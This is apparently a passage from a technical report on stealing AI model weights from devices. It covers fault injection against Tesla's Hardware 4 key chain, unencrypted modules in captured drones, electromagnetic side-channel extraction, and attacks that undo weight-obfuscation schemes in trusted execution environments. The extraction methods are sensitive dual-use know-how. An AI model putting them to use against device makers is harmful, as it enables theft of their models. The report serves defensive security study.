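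The researchers then turned to Hardware 4, the generation that Tesla introduced in 2023. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reports 292 successes in 60,083 attempts, a rate of about 0.49%, or one success in every 206 attempts. The equipment made 33.38 attempts a second, so the whole test took half an hour and a success came about every six seconds on average. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success passes 99% within 30 seconds.

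The team measured this on a single chip, so the result doesn't show how much the rate varies between chips. It also leaves out preparing the board, which required removing more components than on Hardware 3. The attack was otherwise mostly the same, and Kühnapfel and colleagues found no new countermeasures. Much of the equipment was hobbyist electronics.

### The keys that protect the weights

Control of the startup process does not immediately expose the weights on Hardware 4, because Tesla encrypts them separately from the rest of the software. Kühnapfel and colleagues reconstructed the process:

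1. The driving computer asks Tesla's servers for the weights and downloads them in encrypted form. Decrypting them takes a weight encryption key.
2. The servers send this key in a locked package, which the computer can open with a private key of its own. Tesla signs the package to prove where it came from.
3. A small helper processor inside the main chip checks the signature and opens the package, using a secret that the chip's security hardware derives from its built-in keys. It then encrypts the weight key again, under a key that belongs to the chip, and saves it in storage.
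4. When the car needs its networks, the chip loads the encrypted weights into memory reserved for the AI processor, unlocks the weight key and decrypts the weights there. The decrypted weights never leave that memory.

The weak point is in the third step. While the helper processor handles the weight key, its memory holds an unencrypted copy. The chip's own keys are better protected because they stay in key slots, parts of the encryption hardware that can use a key without letting software read it.

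The researchers' list of what an attacker can extract reflects this difference. It includes the weight encryption key, the board key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers and, with a question mark, the key that encrypts the computer's storage. The chip's root key and the keys the chip uses for its own encryption and authentication "seem to be safe".

Kühnapfel and colleagues do not report decrypting any weights, but they say the attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, particularly the weights. That conclusion is reasonable, because someone with the encrypted file and the key should be able to decrypt the file on an ordinary computer, without reading the AI processor's protected memory. But the decrypted numbers would still be in a form meant for Tesla's own processor, and the attacker would need to work out how they fit together. This kind of problem led Tencent Keen Security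 Lab to treat an unencrypted network as a black box.

The safe root keys may protect Tesla less than they seem to, because an attacker who controls the helper processor can have the chip unlock the weight key with them, without ever reading them. Similarly, a phone app decrypts its own model into memory, where an attacker can read it. But the root keys tie the attacker to the physical chip. If Tesla sends out new weights under a new key, the attacker probably has to go back to a working computer to unlock that key, and Tesla could refuse to send anything to a computer it knows to be scrapped.

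It is also unclear whether each car has its own weight key or all cars share one. With a shared key, an attacker who compromises one car's computer could decrypt the file from any other car. Separate keys would limit the attacker to that car's own file, but the attacker would still have the other cars' weights if every file contains the same ones.

### What it would cost

The economics of extraction depend mostly on how many devices the attacker has to open. Suppose that working out the attack costs *F*, a device costs *P*, the labour for each device costs *L* once the method works, and the attacker can resell the device for *R*. Opening *n* devices then costs

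*C* = *F* + *n*(*P* + *L* − *R*).

The figures below are illustrative except for the $250 purchase price, which is in the middle of the range xdavidhu found. Working out the attack takes 400 hours at $100 an hour, or $40,000. For each device, the attacker then pays $250, spends one more hour of work worth $100, and resells the device for $150, for a net cost of $200. The first copy of the model therefore costs $40,200. If a million devices share that model, this is about four cents for each device whose model is exposed.

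| What differs between devices | Devices to open to get the weights of all one million | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | $40,200 |
| The keys only | 1 | $40,200 |
| The keys and the weights | 1,000,000 | About $200 million |

Giving every device its own key doesn't raise an attacker's cost if the decrypted model is the same everywhere. The cost rises only if the weights also differ, and only for an attacker who needs the exact weights of many devices, for example to prepare adversarial examples against each one. A competitor who just wants a good driving model could use any of the million versions and would still pay $40,200.

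The cost of an attack depends mainly on the labour of working it out, and encryption and secure hardware help the maker mainly by increasing that labour. The price of the hardware hardly matters, since ruining a board that could have been resold adds only $150. For a device with readable files, *F* might be $1,000 and the whole job would cost $1,200. The cost can also fall after someone publishes a method, as the Berlin team found when most of its Hardware 3 attack worked on Hardware 4.

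Whether the theft pays depends on what the copy is worth to the thief. Sun and colleagues found face-recognition licences priced at $50,000 a year or more, so a thief who would otherwise have bought one would save a little under $10,000 in the first year. If the theft took twice the labour, the thief would lose money. The saving would be much larger when measured against their estimate for building such a model from scratch, but that estimate is rough and is for a different kind of product. A driving model would probably cost far more to develop, but it would be harder to use without Tesla's cameras and processor.

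Updates make theft more expensive for an attacker who wants the latest version of a model. A car maker may replace its AI model several times a year, so a copy from a scrapped car goes out of date after the car leaves the road. The attacker therefore has a reason to keep the device, or to buy a newer one, instead of reselling it straight away.

### Captured drones

Russian drones shot down in Ukraine are the best-documented case of captured AI hardware. They are weapons, but many run their models on the Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells to students and developers from $249.

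On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Its operators had sent it towards the station, but its software chose the final target, according to a New York Times investigation that The Insider and other outlets summarised. It hit an apartment building before reaching the station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators recovered the AI modules from this attack and from intact test drones, and that none of them were encrypted. The investigators could examine the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code listing the types of object it was trained to attack. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also describes the object-recognition code as readable.

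None of these reports mentions the model's weights or describes anyone copying the model or running it elsewhere. The weights were probably readable too, since the drone had to carry its model and the modules had no encryption. If investigators did copy the model, they may have good reasons not to publish that.

The other captured weapons provide even less evidence about models. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, describes only the hardware of a Shahed attack drone, including an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* likewise reports a Jetson module in an S-71 missile and infers from it that the missile may use AI to recognise images. A Jetson in the wreckage shows that the weapon could run a model, but not whether a model survived or in what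 condition.

The captor of a drone also wants something different from the buyer of a resold phone. Ukraine gains more from knowing how the drone chooses targets than from having a copy of its model. In Zaporizhzhia, people have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Tom's Hardware doesn't say whether the recovered code prompted this, but the list of target types would be enough to show which objects to disguise.

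## Can a model be reconstructed from a chip's electromagnetic signals?

Researchers have worked out the layer-by-layer layout of real image models by measuring the electromagnetic field around a chip, but they have had much less success recovering the weights. One of the strongest attacks so far recovered, by its team's own count, about 9,600 of a network's 5.3 million weights. An attacker can simply copy a readable model file from a phone or from the unencrypted computer in a captured drone, so electromagnetic measurement matters mainly for devices that prevent their owners from reading the weights.

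### Why a chip gives off readable signals

A processor holds each bit as a voltage, high for 1 and low for 0. When a bit changes, transistors switch and move a little electric charge, which produces a magnetic field. Changing many bits at once takes more current than changing a few, so the strength of the field depends slightly on the numbers in the calculation. A small coil next to the chip turns the field into a voltage, which an oscilloscope samples billions of times a second. Engineers call the recording of one run a trace.

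Attackers predict the signal with simple rules. They can count the 1s in a binary number (its Hamming weight), assuming that more 1s mean more current, or count the bits that change when a new number overwrites an old one (the Hamming distance).

A model's layout is much easier to see in a recording of a chip's electromagnetic signals than its weights are. Each kind of layer has its own duration and rhythm, which can show up in a single recording. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded a small language model running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and could make out its 16 main blocks one after another. A single weight's effect on the signal is much smaller than the noise from the rest of the chip, so an attacker has to combine thousands or millions of recordings to detect it.

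### Recovering the layout

Recognising a known design is the easiest task. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) ran 15 popular image networks on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer, with its graphics processor slowed to 76 megahertz. They could tell the networks apart by the shape of the signal and the running time, and an attacker would need only one recording of the signal. But the attacker has to know beforehand that the device is running one of the 15. That is often a fair guess, since developers tend to use a proven design rather than invent their own.

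In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction. They attacked the Edge TPU, a Google chip that runs AI models in small devices, after taking the fan and heat sink off its development board. They first recorded the chip's electromagnetic signals while it ran the unknown model. Then they recorded models of their own on the same hardware, one for each of about 5,500 possible combinations of first-layer settings, such as type and size. They slid each of these recordings along the recording of the unknown model and measured how closely the two matched. The best match gave them the first layer's settings and the point where the layer began. They fixed that layer, tried every possible second layer after it, and repeated the process to the end of the network.

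An attacker works through the network's layers in order because a layer's signal also depends on how much data it receives from the layers before it. Preparing in advance for every combination of two layers would require more than 25 million recordings. Working in order requires about 5,500 per layer, which takes roughly three hours. At that rate, the smallest network in the study, with 28 layers, takes three and a half days, and the largest, with 242, takes a month.

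Kurian and colleagues tested 18 image models and got every setting right in 14 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.91%. The mistakes were small. In one model, they counted 963 outputs in a layer that had 965. However, the accuracy figure doesn't cover some of the connections between layers. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers take input from more than one earlier layer. When a layer joined two sets of data together, the researchers couldn't tell from the signal where the second set came from. When a layer added them, the researchers could find the source only by setting weights in the target model to zero, which an attacker may be unable to do. For their tests, they assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly.

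The attack recovers a model's layer settings, but the researchers state in their paper that it does not extract weights. A network with the right layers and no learned weights gives useless answers, so a thief would still have to train it, for example by distillation, or get the weights another way. NC State's release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, makes the result sound like theft of the whole model. It says the technique recreated a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy, but that percentage applies to layer settings. It also quotes Kurian as saying that the team "effectively made a copy of the AI model", though Kurian says more accurately elsewhere in the release that the team found the details it "would need to make a copy".

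### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

To find a weight, attackers use correlation analysis, which security researchers first developed to extract secret encryption keys. They feed the device known inputs and record an electromagnetic trace for each. They then guess the weight, work out what the chip would calculate for each input if the guess were right, and predict the signal from the number of 1s in each result when written in binary. If the guess is good, the predictions rise and fall with the measurements.

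Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the attacker measures signals of 24, 18, 38 and 33 in arbitrary units. The weight could be 2, 3 or 5.

| Guess | Products | Number of 1s in each product | Correlation with the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 6, 10, 14 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | −0.27 |

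The last column is Pearson's correlation coefficient. If *h*ᵢ is the prediction for input *i*, *m*ᵢ is the measurement, and a bar marks an average, then

*r* = Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*) / √[Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)² · Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)²].

A correlation of 1 means that predictions and measurements rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The attacker keeps the guess of 3. With only four measurements, this result could be luck, and on a real chip the correct guess may correlate only slightly better than the others, so attackers collect many traces.

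A guess of 6 would have tied with 3, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing how many 1s it has. The next steps of the calculation can break such ties. The chip adds up a layer's total one product at a time. If *s*ⱼ is the running total after *j* products, then *s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ. An attacker who knows the earlier weights can calculate *s*ⱼ₋₁, so the only unknown is *w*ⱼ.

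These running totals make the attack feasible because they let an attacker guess the weights one at a time. Nine 8-bit weights then require only 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, whereas guessing all nine together would mean searching 2⁷² possible combinations, far too many to test.

### What BarraCUDA recovered

*BarraCUDA* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) extended this method to Nvidia's graphics processors. It assumes an attacker who has the device in hand, already knows the model's layout and can see the inputs. Some of the experiments also require the attacker to choose the inputs. The attacker first runs models with the same layout and known weights to learn when in the trace each weight affects the signal.

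*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that BarraCUDA needed around 15 million traces over ten days. That figure comes from the first version of the BarraCUDA work, which recovered only 12 numbers from two layers, each with five weights and one bias (a learned number that the layer adds to its total).

In a later version, the team attacked EfficientNet-B0, a real image network, with its 5.3 million weights set to random values instead of trained ones. On the Jetson Nano, with 16-bit weights, they list 9,564 parameters extracted from the first two layers, or about 0.2% of the network, but the paper's text describes extracting only "a kernel", a small group of weights, from these layers. Some parameters took up to 20 million traces. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, with 8-bit weights, the team extracted 316 parameters from the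 first layer, using up to 3 million traces.

On the Orin, the attack got no further because the chip multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the results in a single step. From the second layer on, an attacker has to guess four weights together, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. In a separate test on a single-layer network, Horváth and colleagues avoided this by setting three of the four inputs to zero, so that only one weight affected the result. This is harder in later layers, whose inputs are the outputs of the layer before.

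The team's claims became narrower as its targets became more realistic. In the first abstract, the team wrote that BarraCUDA can "completely extract the parameters of neural networks". In the conference version of *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) write only that the attack can recover parameters of real-world networks, which fits the evidence better.

A follow-up, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), needed far fewer measurements. It attacked the Orin's Tensor Cores, the circuits that modern graphics processors use for most AI work. These circuits multiply the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. BarraCUDA had predicted the signal from one of these calculations and treated the rest as noise, whereas Kraken predicts the combined signal of all 16. Kraken recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network. The paper gives the average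 number of traces inconsistently, as both 100,000 and 300,000, but either is far below the millions that BarraCUDA needed. In one example that combined signals from three moments in the calculation, the correct weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces. Kraken still relied on setting three of every four inputs to zero.

### Language models

When Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their survey, side-channel research had mostly dealt with image networks. They described transformers, the design behind today's language models, as largely unexplored. Two 2026 papers have begun to address this gap, though neither extracts a language model.

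Kraken includes a test on Llama 3.2 1B, a small public language model from Meta, running on a desktop graphics card. The researchers placed an antenna a metre from the card, behind glass, and recorded 2 million traces of its electromagnetic signal. They tried to identify one weight in each of three parts of the model's first layer, assuming they already knew the seven weights that the chip combined with it. Of 5,106 possible values, the correct one ranked first in one case, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The signal therefore still carries some information about individual weights a metre away, but the researchers say exploiting it is not yet practical.

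Alhalawani and colleagues ran the same Llama model on their Raspberry Pi and tried to identify the words it produced from the chip's electromagnetic signal, using the model's public weights to interpret it. Their system picked the right word from 50 health and privacy terms 97.2% of the time. For words it had not been trained on, the right one was among its top 100 candidates, out of the model's 128,256 tokens, 67% of the time. They got these results with the processor held at a fixed speed and a probe directly under the chip. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues similarly reconstructed the images that an Edge TPU was processing.

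Stealing weights and spying on users are closely related problems because the signal comes from multiplying weights by data. An attacker who knows either one can look for the other. When the model is public, the weights are already known, so the greater worry is that an attacker will look for the user's data.

### From thousands of weights to billions

A bigger model does not necessarily need more traces, because every run uses all or most of the weights and the same traces can be used to recover each one. Horváth and colleagues expected to need the same number for further layers of the 16-bit network. However, the traces get longer, and each additional weight requires more computation. The team lacked the resources to extract all of EfficientNet-B0, but thought that a well-funded company or a government could do it.

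An early error also spoils later predictions, because the attacker needs the weights of one layer to calculate the inputs of the next. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that even minor noise can noticeably reduce the accuracy of the finished copy.

Quantization leaves fewer possible values for each weight, but a chip can reduce this advantage to the attacker by processing more weights in each step. A 1-bit weight, as in the phone version of Bonsai 27B, has only two possible values, and heavily quantized networks are especially vulnerable according to the survey. But if the chip adds up 32 one-bit weights at once, the attacker again faces 2³² combinations, the same number that stopped BarraCUDA on the Orin.

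For Llama, Horvath and colleagues estimate that finding a 16-bit weight among seven unknown neighbours takes up to 2⁴⁴ guesses, or about 18 trillion. A computer testing a trillion guesses a second would take about 18 seconds for each weight and more than 500 years for a billion weights. Even this estimate assumes that the attacker can hold the other seven products constant, which is difficult in a language model because a fixed table turns each word into numbers before the first layer. The researchers suggest that forcing the values might take laser equipment.

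An attacker has better prospects if they want only the LoRA adapter that a maker has added to a public model, which is the target Horvath and colleagues have in mind. At the same speed, extracting an adapter with a million weights would take about seven months. But an attacker with this much skill and equipment would first look for a shortcut, such as the fault injection that exposed Tesla's weight key, and would measure weights one by one only if every shortcut failed.

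### What it costs to hide the signal

Masking breaks the link between a weight and the signal by splitting the weight into random parts. A chip might handle a weight of 3 as 10 and −7 on one run and as −4 and 7 on the next. It multiplies each part by the input and keeps the results separate until the layer's total is complete. By then the total depends on too many weights to guess. Masking requires at least twice as many multiplications, plus a supply of random numbers. An attacker can still defeat it by combining the signals from both parts, but this takes many more traces.

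Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications on every run, so the attacker no longer knows which weight is in use at a given moment. If nine multiplications are shuffled, the right one falls at the expected moment one time in nine, and the correlation drops to about a ninth. The number of traces an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of that reduction, so it rises about 81-fold. That increase would have made the BarraCUDA attack impractical. But applied to Kraken's 100,000 traces, it gives about 8 million, fewer than the BarraCUDA team recorded in ten days. An attacker who adds up the signal from all nine moments would need fewer still.

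Deliberately adding electrical noise works similarly. An attacker needs about four times as many traces if the total noise doubles, but the chip constantly uses extra power to produce the added noise.

Mohammadi and colleagues report that masking, shuffling and noise all use more power, and that masking and shuffling also slow the chip down. They give no percentages, so a device maker can't tell from the survey whether a masked model would still run fast enough on a phone or in a car. As a separate defence to hide the model's layout, Kurian and colleagues suggest adding dummy operations at random points, which would disrupt their layer-by-layer matching but also waste computing time.

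A metal shield would stop an antenna a metre away from picking up the signals, but the owner of a device can remove it. In response to BarraCUDA, Nvidia rated the problem as low severity and advised users to prevent physical access to secure systems. That advice is sensible for a data centre, but it likewise doesn't help a maker that sells the hardware to the person it wants to keep out. Such a maker could limit the overhead of masking by applying it only to its own additions to a public model.

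## Can encryption and secure hardware hide a model from the device's owner?

Secure hardware can hide a model from an owner who controls all of a device's ordinary software, as long as readable weights never leave the protected part of the chip. In one prototype, a language model that ran entirely behind this protection was only modestly slower than the same model without it. Another approach reduces the amount of protected computation by giving disguised weights to an unprotected AI chip, but researchers have defeated five published methods of disguising weights and recovered working models. An owner who attacks the hardware itself is harder to stop, and the design that best protects the device's memory has not been built.

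### Why encryption alone is not enough

The attacks on encrypted phone apps worked because a phone has to decrypt a model's weights before it can multiply the user's data by them.

Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted numbers, would avoid this step. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes it as often too slow for language models that have to answer quickly. The model's answers would also be encrypted, so the device would still need a key or a connection to the maker's server to read them.

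The practical alternative is to decrypt the weights somewhere the owner can't read them. Many phones can do this with TrustZone, the trusted execution environment (TEE) built into Arm processors. The processor switches between a normal state, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure state, which runs a very small operating system and a few trusted programs. A memory controller blocks requests for protected memory from the normal state and from any component the secure system hasn't approved. The second restriction matters because cameras, AI chips and other parts can read memory without going through the main processor.

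An owner who has taken over Android still can't read the data being processed in the trusted execution environment (TEE). The model file can be kept encrypted in ordinary storage, with its decryption key itself encrypted by a hardware key that only the TEE can use.

### Running the whole model inside

Phone makers designed TEEs for small programs, and language models need far more memory. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, tested an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B, a public model from Meta whose weights take up about 8 gigabytes. Permanently reserving that much memory for the TEE would leave too little for other apps. When the TEE claimed the memory only as needed, a simple version of the system took 11.6 seconds to get ready. It then took another 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt, because only ordinary software could use the AI chip and the TEE had to do all the computation on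 the main processor.

Part of the delay occurs because TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken stretches of memory. The phone has to move other apps' data out of a stretch before the TEE can use it, which took up to 4.2 seconds with 8 gigabytes.

TZ-LLM, the team's own system, avoids most of the wait. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the TEE can start calculating with the first layer while it loads and decrypts the later ones. Afterwards it frees memory in reverse order, which keeps the protected memory in one continuous block and, if there is room, leaves the first layers ready for the next request.

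The TEE also needs safe access to the AI chip. The chip's normal driver, the software that operates it, has about 60,000 lines of code. If the whole driver moved into the TEE, any flaw in it could expose the weights. Wang and colleagues therefore left it outside, where it schedules the chip's jobs. A second driver of about 1,000 lines inside the TEE handles the protected jobs. Before each one, it blocks ordinary software from the chip's controls, waits for any earlier job to finish, and only then lets the chip read protected memory.

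Wang and colleagues tested four models, with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, on a single-board computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The fair baseline is an unprotected model that the device also loads from storage for each request. Compared with that baseline, they report that the protected models took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average to produce the first token, depending on the model and the task, and produced later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

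The result looks worse when compared with an unprotected model that is already in memory. In short chats, the protected model took about 2.5 to 3.7 times as long to produce its first token, because loading took up most of the time. With the longer prompts of two other benchmarks, it took only 8% to 21% longer. A phone could narrow the gap by keeping more of the model in protected memory between requests, but that would leave less memory for other apps.

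TZ-LLM is less suited to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. It loads all the weights because the ones needed can't be predicted. It would therefore be a poor match for a model like Apple's with 20 billion weights, which fits on a phone only because the device loads a small part at a time.

Wang and colleagues needed to add only about 110 lines of code to the TEE's operating system and 364 to the Linux kernel. But an app developer with a valuable model normally can't make these changes. The company that controls the phone's secure software would have to make them.

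TZ-LLM conceals the model's weights, but ordinary software can still see how much memory the TEE requests for each part of the model and how long each job on the AI chip takes. These measurements may reveal the model's architecture.

### Sending disguised weights to a faster chip

Most earlier research assumed that the TEE could not use the AI chip or graphics processor, so researchers looked for a way to run the heavy multiplication on the unprotected chip without exposing the weights. They used obfuscation, which disguises the weights with a reversible transformation before untrusted hardware handles them.

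Write *X* for the data entering a layer, a table with *m* rows and *n* columns, and *W* for the layer's weights, a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. The layer has to produce the product *XW*. With obfuscation, this takes three steps:

1. The TEE disguises the weights as *O*(*W*) and releases them.
2. The fast chip, which the owner can observe, calculates *X* · *O*(*W*).
3. The TEE removes the effect of the disguise from the result, leaving *XW*.

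The most secure disguise is to add a random number to every weight. If *R* is the table of random numbers, the fast chip returns *X*(*W* + *R*) = *XW* + *XR*, and the TEE has to subtract *XR*. It can't calculate *XR* in advance, because *X* depends on what the user types. Calculating *XR* takes *mn*² multiplications, as many as calculating *XW*, so the TEE saves no work by using the fast chip.

Practical schemes reduce computation by giving the disguise a simple structure. Zhou and colleagues break the published schemes down into four components. The table below compares these components with a fully random mask for a layer with *m* = 768 and *n* = 768, the size used in BERT-Base, a small and much-studied language model.

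| Disguise | What the owner sees | What the TEE must do afterwards | Multiplications or divisions in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random mask *R* | *W* + *R* | Subtract *XR* | 453 million |
| Sparse mask *S*, changing 1% of the weights | *W* + *S* | Subtract *XS* | 4.5 million |
| Low-rank mask *ab*ᵀ | *W* + *ab*ᵀ | Subtract (*Xa*)*b*ᵀ | 1.2 million |
| Scaling each column | *WD* | Divide each column by its factor | 0.6 million |
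| Reordering the columns | *W*Π | Put the columns back in order | None |

A sparse mask is mostly zeros, so the TEE can skip nearly all of the work. A low-rank mask changes every weight, but each of its columns is a multiple of one secret column *a*. The TEE multiplies *X* by *a* once and then scales the result for each column, instead of starting again every time. (A mask of rank *r* uses *r* secret columns and takes 2*mnr* multiplications.)

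### How an attacker sees through the disguise

The structure that saves work also reveals information about the secret weights. Suppose a layer's weights form two columns, (1, 3) and (2, 1). The TEE doubles the first column, triples the second and swaps them, so the owner sees (6, 3) and (2, 6). Drawn as arrows, the columns have new lengths and a new order, but (6, 3) still points in the same direction as (2, 1), and (2, 6) in the same direction as (1, 3).

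An attacker can use these directions because many makers start from a public model and adjust it. Suppose the public model's columns were (1.1, 2.9) and (2.1, 0.9), and the maker's private training moved them slightly. The attacker compares the directions of two vectors *u* and *v* using cosine similarity, cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

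| Column the owner sees | Similarity to public column (1.1, 2.9) | Similarity to public column (2.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | 0.74 | 0.998 |
| (2, 6) | 0.999 | 0.66 |

The attacker uses the best matches to undo the swap, then compares lengths to undo the scaling. The column (6, 3) is 2.94 times as long as its public partner, so the attacker divides it by 2.94 and gets (2.04, 1.02), very close to the secret (2, 1). The direction is exactly right, and a little further training can correct the small error in length.

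Matching is easier in a real model. A column of BERT-Base has 768 numbers, and two unrelated columns of that length are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the true match stands out. A sparse mask does little to hide the match, because changing a few of the 768 numbers barely changes the column's direction.

ArrowMatch, an attack from 2025, works on this principle. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ArrowMatch exposed weaknesses in five widely adopted schemes, and that its inventors then proposed a defence called ArrowCloak, which combines scaling and reordering with a low-rank mask. For each secret column *w*ᵢ, the owner sees *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*, where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are secret numbers and *v* is a secret column shared by the whole layer. Adding a multiple of *v* changes every column's direction, so ArrowMatch did little better against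 ArrowCloak than an attacker who had never seen the weights.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that undoing the disguise would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that underlies much modern cryptography. To show this, they would have had to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Instead, they rewrote their own formula in that problem's notation, and Liu and colleagues point out that this does not show ArrowCloak is hard to break.

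An attacker can undo this disguise because every column contains some amount of the same *v*, and a standard method called singular value decomposition can find a direction that many columns share. Removing *v* would leave too little to compare in the two-number example, but in a column of 768 numbers it leaves 767 dimensions, which is plenty. Liu and colleagues matched at least 99.92% of the columns in six tests, using only the disguised weights and the public model. Their rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

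The defender could use more secret columns. When Liu and colleagues tried a mask of rank 64 on BERT-Base, the rebuilt model still agreed with the original 95.5% of the time. At rank 512, agreement fell to 48%, about what guessing would give on a task with two possible answers. But each secret column adds work for the TEE. In BERT-Base's square layers, removing a mask of rank *r* takes 2*r*/*n* times as much work as the original multiplication, which is a sixth at rank 64 and four thirds at rank 512. At rank 512, the TEE would therefore do less work if it performed the whole multiplication itself. In the model's larger layers, the rank-512 mask would save the TEE only about 17% of the work.

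### The Collapse study

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested whether combining the disguises would work better. They proved that every efficient combination of the four ingredients, however many times a designer stacks them, reduces to the same formula, (*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π, where *L* is a low-rank mask. They then built an attack on that formula and called it Collapse.

Changing a model's secret mask more often can make the model easier to steal. Many schemes change the mask regularly so that an attacker can't study one for long, but each change gives the device's owner another masked copy of the same weights. Collapse exploits this by lining up the columns of several copies, comparing four of them to separate the changing masks from the constant weights, and matching directions against the public model. It then trains the result briefly on questions and answers collected from the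 device.

The study covered five published schemes (NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak) and the full combination. The target models were BERT-Base, the image model ViT-Base, and two versions of the Qwen2.5 language model with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The attacker had at most 1% of the original task data.

| What the attacker has, besides 1% of the task data | Average accuracy of the copy |
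|---|---|
| The real weights | 91.1% |
| Weights recovered by Collapse, depending on the scheme | 90.0% to 90.6% |
| Only the public model | 62.5% |
| The disguised weights, used as they are | 40% to 41% |

The last row shows why the schemes may have seemed safe. An attacker who starts training from the disguised weights does worse than one who ignores them. But an attacker who uses Collapse on the same weights does almost as well as one who has the originals.

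All the tests involved classifying text or images, and most language models on phones are larger than the ones tested. Small errors might degrade a copied model more if it writes text. But the attack relies on the algebra of the layers rather than on the task, so there is no obvious reason it would fail on a larger model.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a new disguise. Each column that the owner sees is a blend of two secret columns, and the rows are blended too, so none of the original directions appears unchanged. Against this disguise, Collapse's average accuracy fell to 62.2%, about the same as with the public model alone. But the researchers did not adapt Collapse, which looks for single columns that the new disguise no longer exposes. They left attacks designed for the new scheme to future work and do not claim that it is secure in general. The individual results were also uneven.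 On one task with the smaller Qwen model, the copy reached 66.9%, against 51.2% for an attacker without the weights. That could be chance, or some information may still be getting through.

These schemes are also slow. In the team's prototype, one block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds with the new disguise and 923 with ArrowCloak. The graphics processor spent only about 5 or 6 milliseconds of that calculating, and the rest went on preparing the data, moving it in and out of the TEE and removing the disguise. The prototype's TEE software ran in Python, and a polished product would be much faster. Still, the savings in multiplications don't account for the time spent moving data, which TZ-LLM largely avoids by letting the AI chip read protected memory.

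### Noise prepared in advance

Some schemes hide both the weights and the data passing through the model. TransLinkGuard adds random noise *N* to the data *X* before sending it to the fast chip. The chip returns (*X* + *N*)*W* = *XW* + *NW*, and the TEE must subtract *NW* to recover *XW*. Calculating *NW* from scratch would again be too slow. One shortcut is to prepare a few noise patterns and their products with *W* when the system starts, then mix them in random proportions for each request.

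Saini and colleagues show that this shortcut undoes the protection. However the TEE mixes the *K* patterns, the noise stays in the same *K*-dimensional space. An attacker who records enough requests can identify that space, filter out the noise and work out the secret order of the columns. Recovering the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B took about six minutes. The newer scheme for image networks in *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) also stores the effect of a random mask in advance.

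The attack by Saini and colleagues doesn't need a public model for comparison, so it is more worrying for a company that trained its model from scratch. Such a company would have little to fear from attacks that match directions against those of a public model.

Wang and colleagues describe TEESlice, which splits a model without any disguise for an attacker to undo. The maker trains the model so that the private knowledge ends up in parts that stay inside the TEE, and only the remaining parts go to the fast chip. However, the maker has to change how it builds the model, and the protection depends on the exposed parts containing nothing private.

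### Decrypting the weights on the way to the AI chip

In phones and many small AI computers, the main processor and the AI chip share one pool of memory. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) showed that a user with ordinary administrator rights could copy every weight of three models, byte for byte, from the shared memory of a Jetson AGX Xavier without exploiting a security flaw. The Xavier belongs to the same Nvidia family as the computers in the captured drones.

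His design, published in April 2026, always keeps the weights encrypted in that memory. A small decryption engine between the memory and the AI chip decrypts 64 bytes at a time and passes them straight into the chip's internal memory, which the main processor can't read. When another program needs the AI chip, the hardware first wipes the internal memory.

Decryption normally adds a delay because it can't begin until the data arrives. Tessera avoids this by using the encryption standard AES in counter mode. The engine combines the secret key with the memory address to produce a keystream, a string of random-looking bits. To encrypt or decrypt, it flips the data's bits wherever the keystream has a 1. The AI chip's request for data includes the address, so the engine can prepare the keystream while the memory is still responding. On the Xavier, Naskar measured 16.8 nanoseconds for the keystream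 and 43.2 for the memory, so the keystream is ready before the data arrives.

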